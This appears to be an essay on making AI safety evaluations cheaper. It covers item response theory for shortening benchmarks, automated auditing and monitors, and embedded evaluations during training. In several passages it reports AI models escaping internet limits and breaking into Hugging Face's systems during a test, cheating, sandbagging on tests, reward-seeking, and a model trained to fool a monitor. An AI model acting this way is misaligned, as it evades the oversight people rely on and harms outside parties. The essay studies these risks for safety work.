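Many safety tests contain hundreds of similar questions, and nearly every model passes some of them. Item response theory, a statistical method from human exams, can identify the questions that tell the tester most. It gives each question a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The chance that a model with ability *θ* passes is

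*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

In a safety test, "passing" means responding safely. When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, it passes half the time. The information that the question provides about the model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the tester is least sure what the model will do. Here are three invented questions for a model with an ability of 0:

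| Question | *a* | *b* | Chance of passing | Information | Questions like this needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right difficulty, sharp | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Right difficulty, blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 160 |
| Too hard, sharp | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | about 140 |

An adaptive test starts with a guess at the model's ability, gives the model the question that would be most informative if that guess were right, updates the guess based on the answer, and repeats. Before the test can be used, someone has to estimate *a* and *b* for every question from the answers of many other models.

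In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, using answers from up to 192 models. They then tried short tests on models they had left out of the estimates. On three of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions gave a good estimate of the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that savings varied a lot across six benchmarks. Where a short test could rank models reliably, it needed 80% to 99.9% fewer questions.

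However, most of the 97–99% reduction comes from asking only ten questions rather than from choosing them well. Ten random questions would give the same reduction. The chosen questions had 18–34% less error, but if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, about 15 to 23 random questions would be as accurate. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

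A shorter test also saves mostly on the model's answers, which were already cheap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a model's answers to all 5,255 questions would cost at most $54, plus the cost of marking them. Software asks the questions, so a shorter test frees very little of researchers' time.

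Long agent tasks cost far more, but this method suits them poorly because evaluators have few of them and have run them on too few models to estimate *a* and *b* well. A test for a new danger has no past results to estimate from. If a model is much stronger than those used for the estimates, it will pass almost everything, so no choice of questions will help.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* already uses a similar curve to estimate time horizons, measuring a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The most informative tasks are then those a model completes about half the time. For the newest models, those tasks are very long. METR has too few of them, and they take the most work to build.

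Item response theory might save researchers more time by showing them which benchmarks not to build. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying traits explained 77% of the variation between models on the eight benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measured nearly the same thing, which was how strictly a model refuses harmful requests. Models that did well on those two also tended to refuse harmless requests. An evaluator who checked for overlap could avoid spending months on a benchmark that adds little. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the benchmarks predict how safely a model behaves in real use.

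### Handing the work to software

Automated auditing is meant to reduce the work researchers do by hand. With Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, a researcher describes a situation to explore. One AI model then plays the user and simulates the tools, and another scores the resulting conversations, so the researcher no longer has to write every message or read every transcript.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 transcripts and a researcher needs five minutes to read each one, or about 83 hours in total. If a second model flags 50 as suspicious, and the researcher reads those and a random 95 of the rest, the reading takes about 12 hours. But even if all 95 are harmless, there could still be almost 30 bad transcripts among the 950 that weren't flagged. That may be acceptable when the researcher wants to know how often the tested model flatters its users, but not when a single attempt at sabotage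 matters.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take "considerable work". It also found that a small model could learn to fool an automated monitor when researchers trained it directly against that monitor.

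Evaluators sometimes have to automate their analysis. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

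AI has been less useful for designing tests. METR asked models to propose new evaluations, and its staff found none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This may change soon. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

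Sharing tools saves another kind of work, because evaluators do not each have to build their own. METR has released Hawk, its software for running many evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. METR also published a collection of examples of models cheating or otherwise undermining tests, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test how well different monitors detect this behaviour. METR does not say how many hours Hawk saves. The saving is probably largest for engineers, few of whom would otherwise do foundational research.

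### Cheaper tests may mean more tests

A test that costs 97% less can run 33 times as often for the same money. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues welcome this and suggest using short tests throughout a model's development to compare training methods and catch changes after small updates.

More tests also produce more alarms for people to investigate. For instance, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test or otherwise behaves unlike itself. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones is suspicious. They set the check to wrongly flag 10% of honest models. Testing four honest models a year would produce a false alarm every two or three years. Testing 100 versions of an honest model during training would produce about ten, and if each took a researcher two days to investigate, they would take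 a month of her time.

The check caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model held back on only some questions, and comparing results with the model's past performance caught most of the rest. But the models were sandbagging because a prompt told them to act with maximum caution. A model that had learned to recognise tests and hide its behaviour might be much harder to catch.

Short tests may also stop being useful sooner. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A fixed test of 25 questions would be easier to train on, deliberately or not, than one with thousands.

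### Testing during training

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for Marius Hobbhahn's view that evaluators should start before a model is finished. The models broke in during an internal test, so a careful evaluation in the week before public release would have come too late to prevent it. Testing several versions of a model can also show when a fault appeared, as the study of o3's reward-seeking did.

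Earlier testing does not remove the danger, since the models at OpenAI escaped during a safety test. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that something much smarter than its builders is hard to contain securely.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that frontier companies have promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo wants the evaluators to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims, which could limit the work to questions that matter for a decision. Apollo also warns that evaluators with too few resources may not achieve much.

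Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research group GovAI, want these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They admit this may slow or displace other work for both the evaluators and the company. Keeping just two evaluators at each of four companies would take 368 person-weeks a year, about as much as the hypothetical team spends on thirty releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company to reduce the burden, but these would mostly save lawyers' and managers' time.

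A permanent post at least gives an evaluator a reason to hire someone instead of borrowing a theorist for each new model. Not all staff have to come from AI safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Accenture's consultants probably would not otherwise be working on alignment theory. They could, for example, check whether a company follows its own security rules and leave the tests for deception to specialists.

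Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to judge whether today's alignment techniques are likely to keep working on more capable models, and this task does need alignment researchers. Doing it well requires a better understanding of alignment than anyone has now, so it could create demand for foundational research, or it could take up the time of the few people who do that research.

### Where does the saved time go?

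METR apparently put the effort it saved into other evaluation work. This fits its plans for 2026, which were mainly to assess risks, measure capabilities and monitor AI systems. It also hoped to start tracking unintended behaviour and working on safety cases for alignment, which may be the closest of its plans to foundational research.

This is not surprising, because METR still has more evaluation to do than it can manage. METR says its "limited capacity" means it measures the time horizons of some models late and skips others entirely. A researcher who saves a week by automating one test can spend it on a model that METR would otherwise have missed. Evaluators will probably use the time they save to run more tests until they clear that backlog, or until their directors decide in advance to reserve some of that time for other work.
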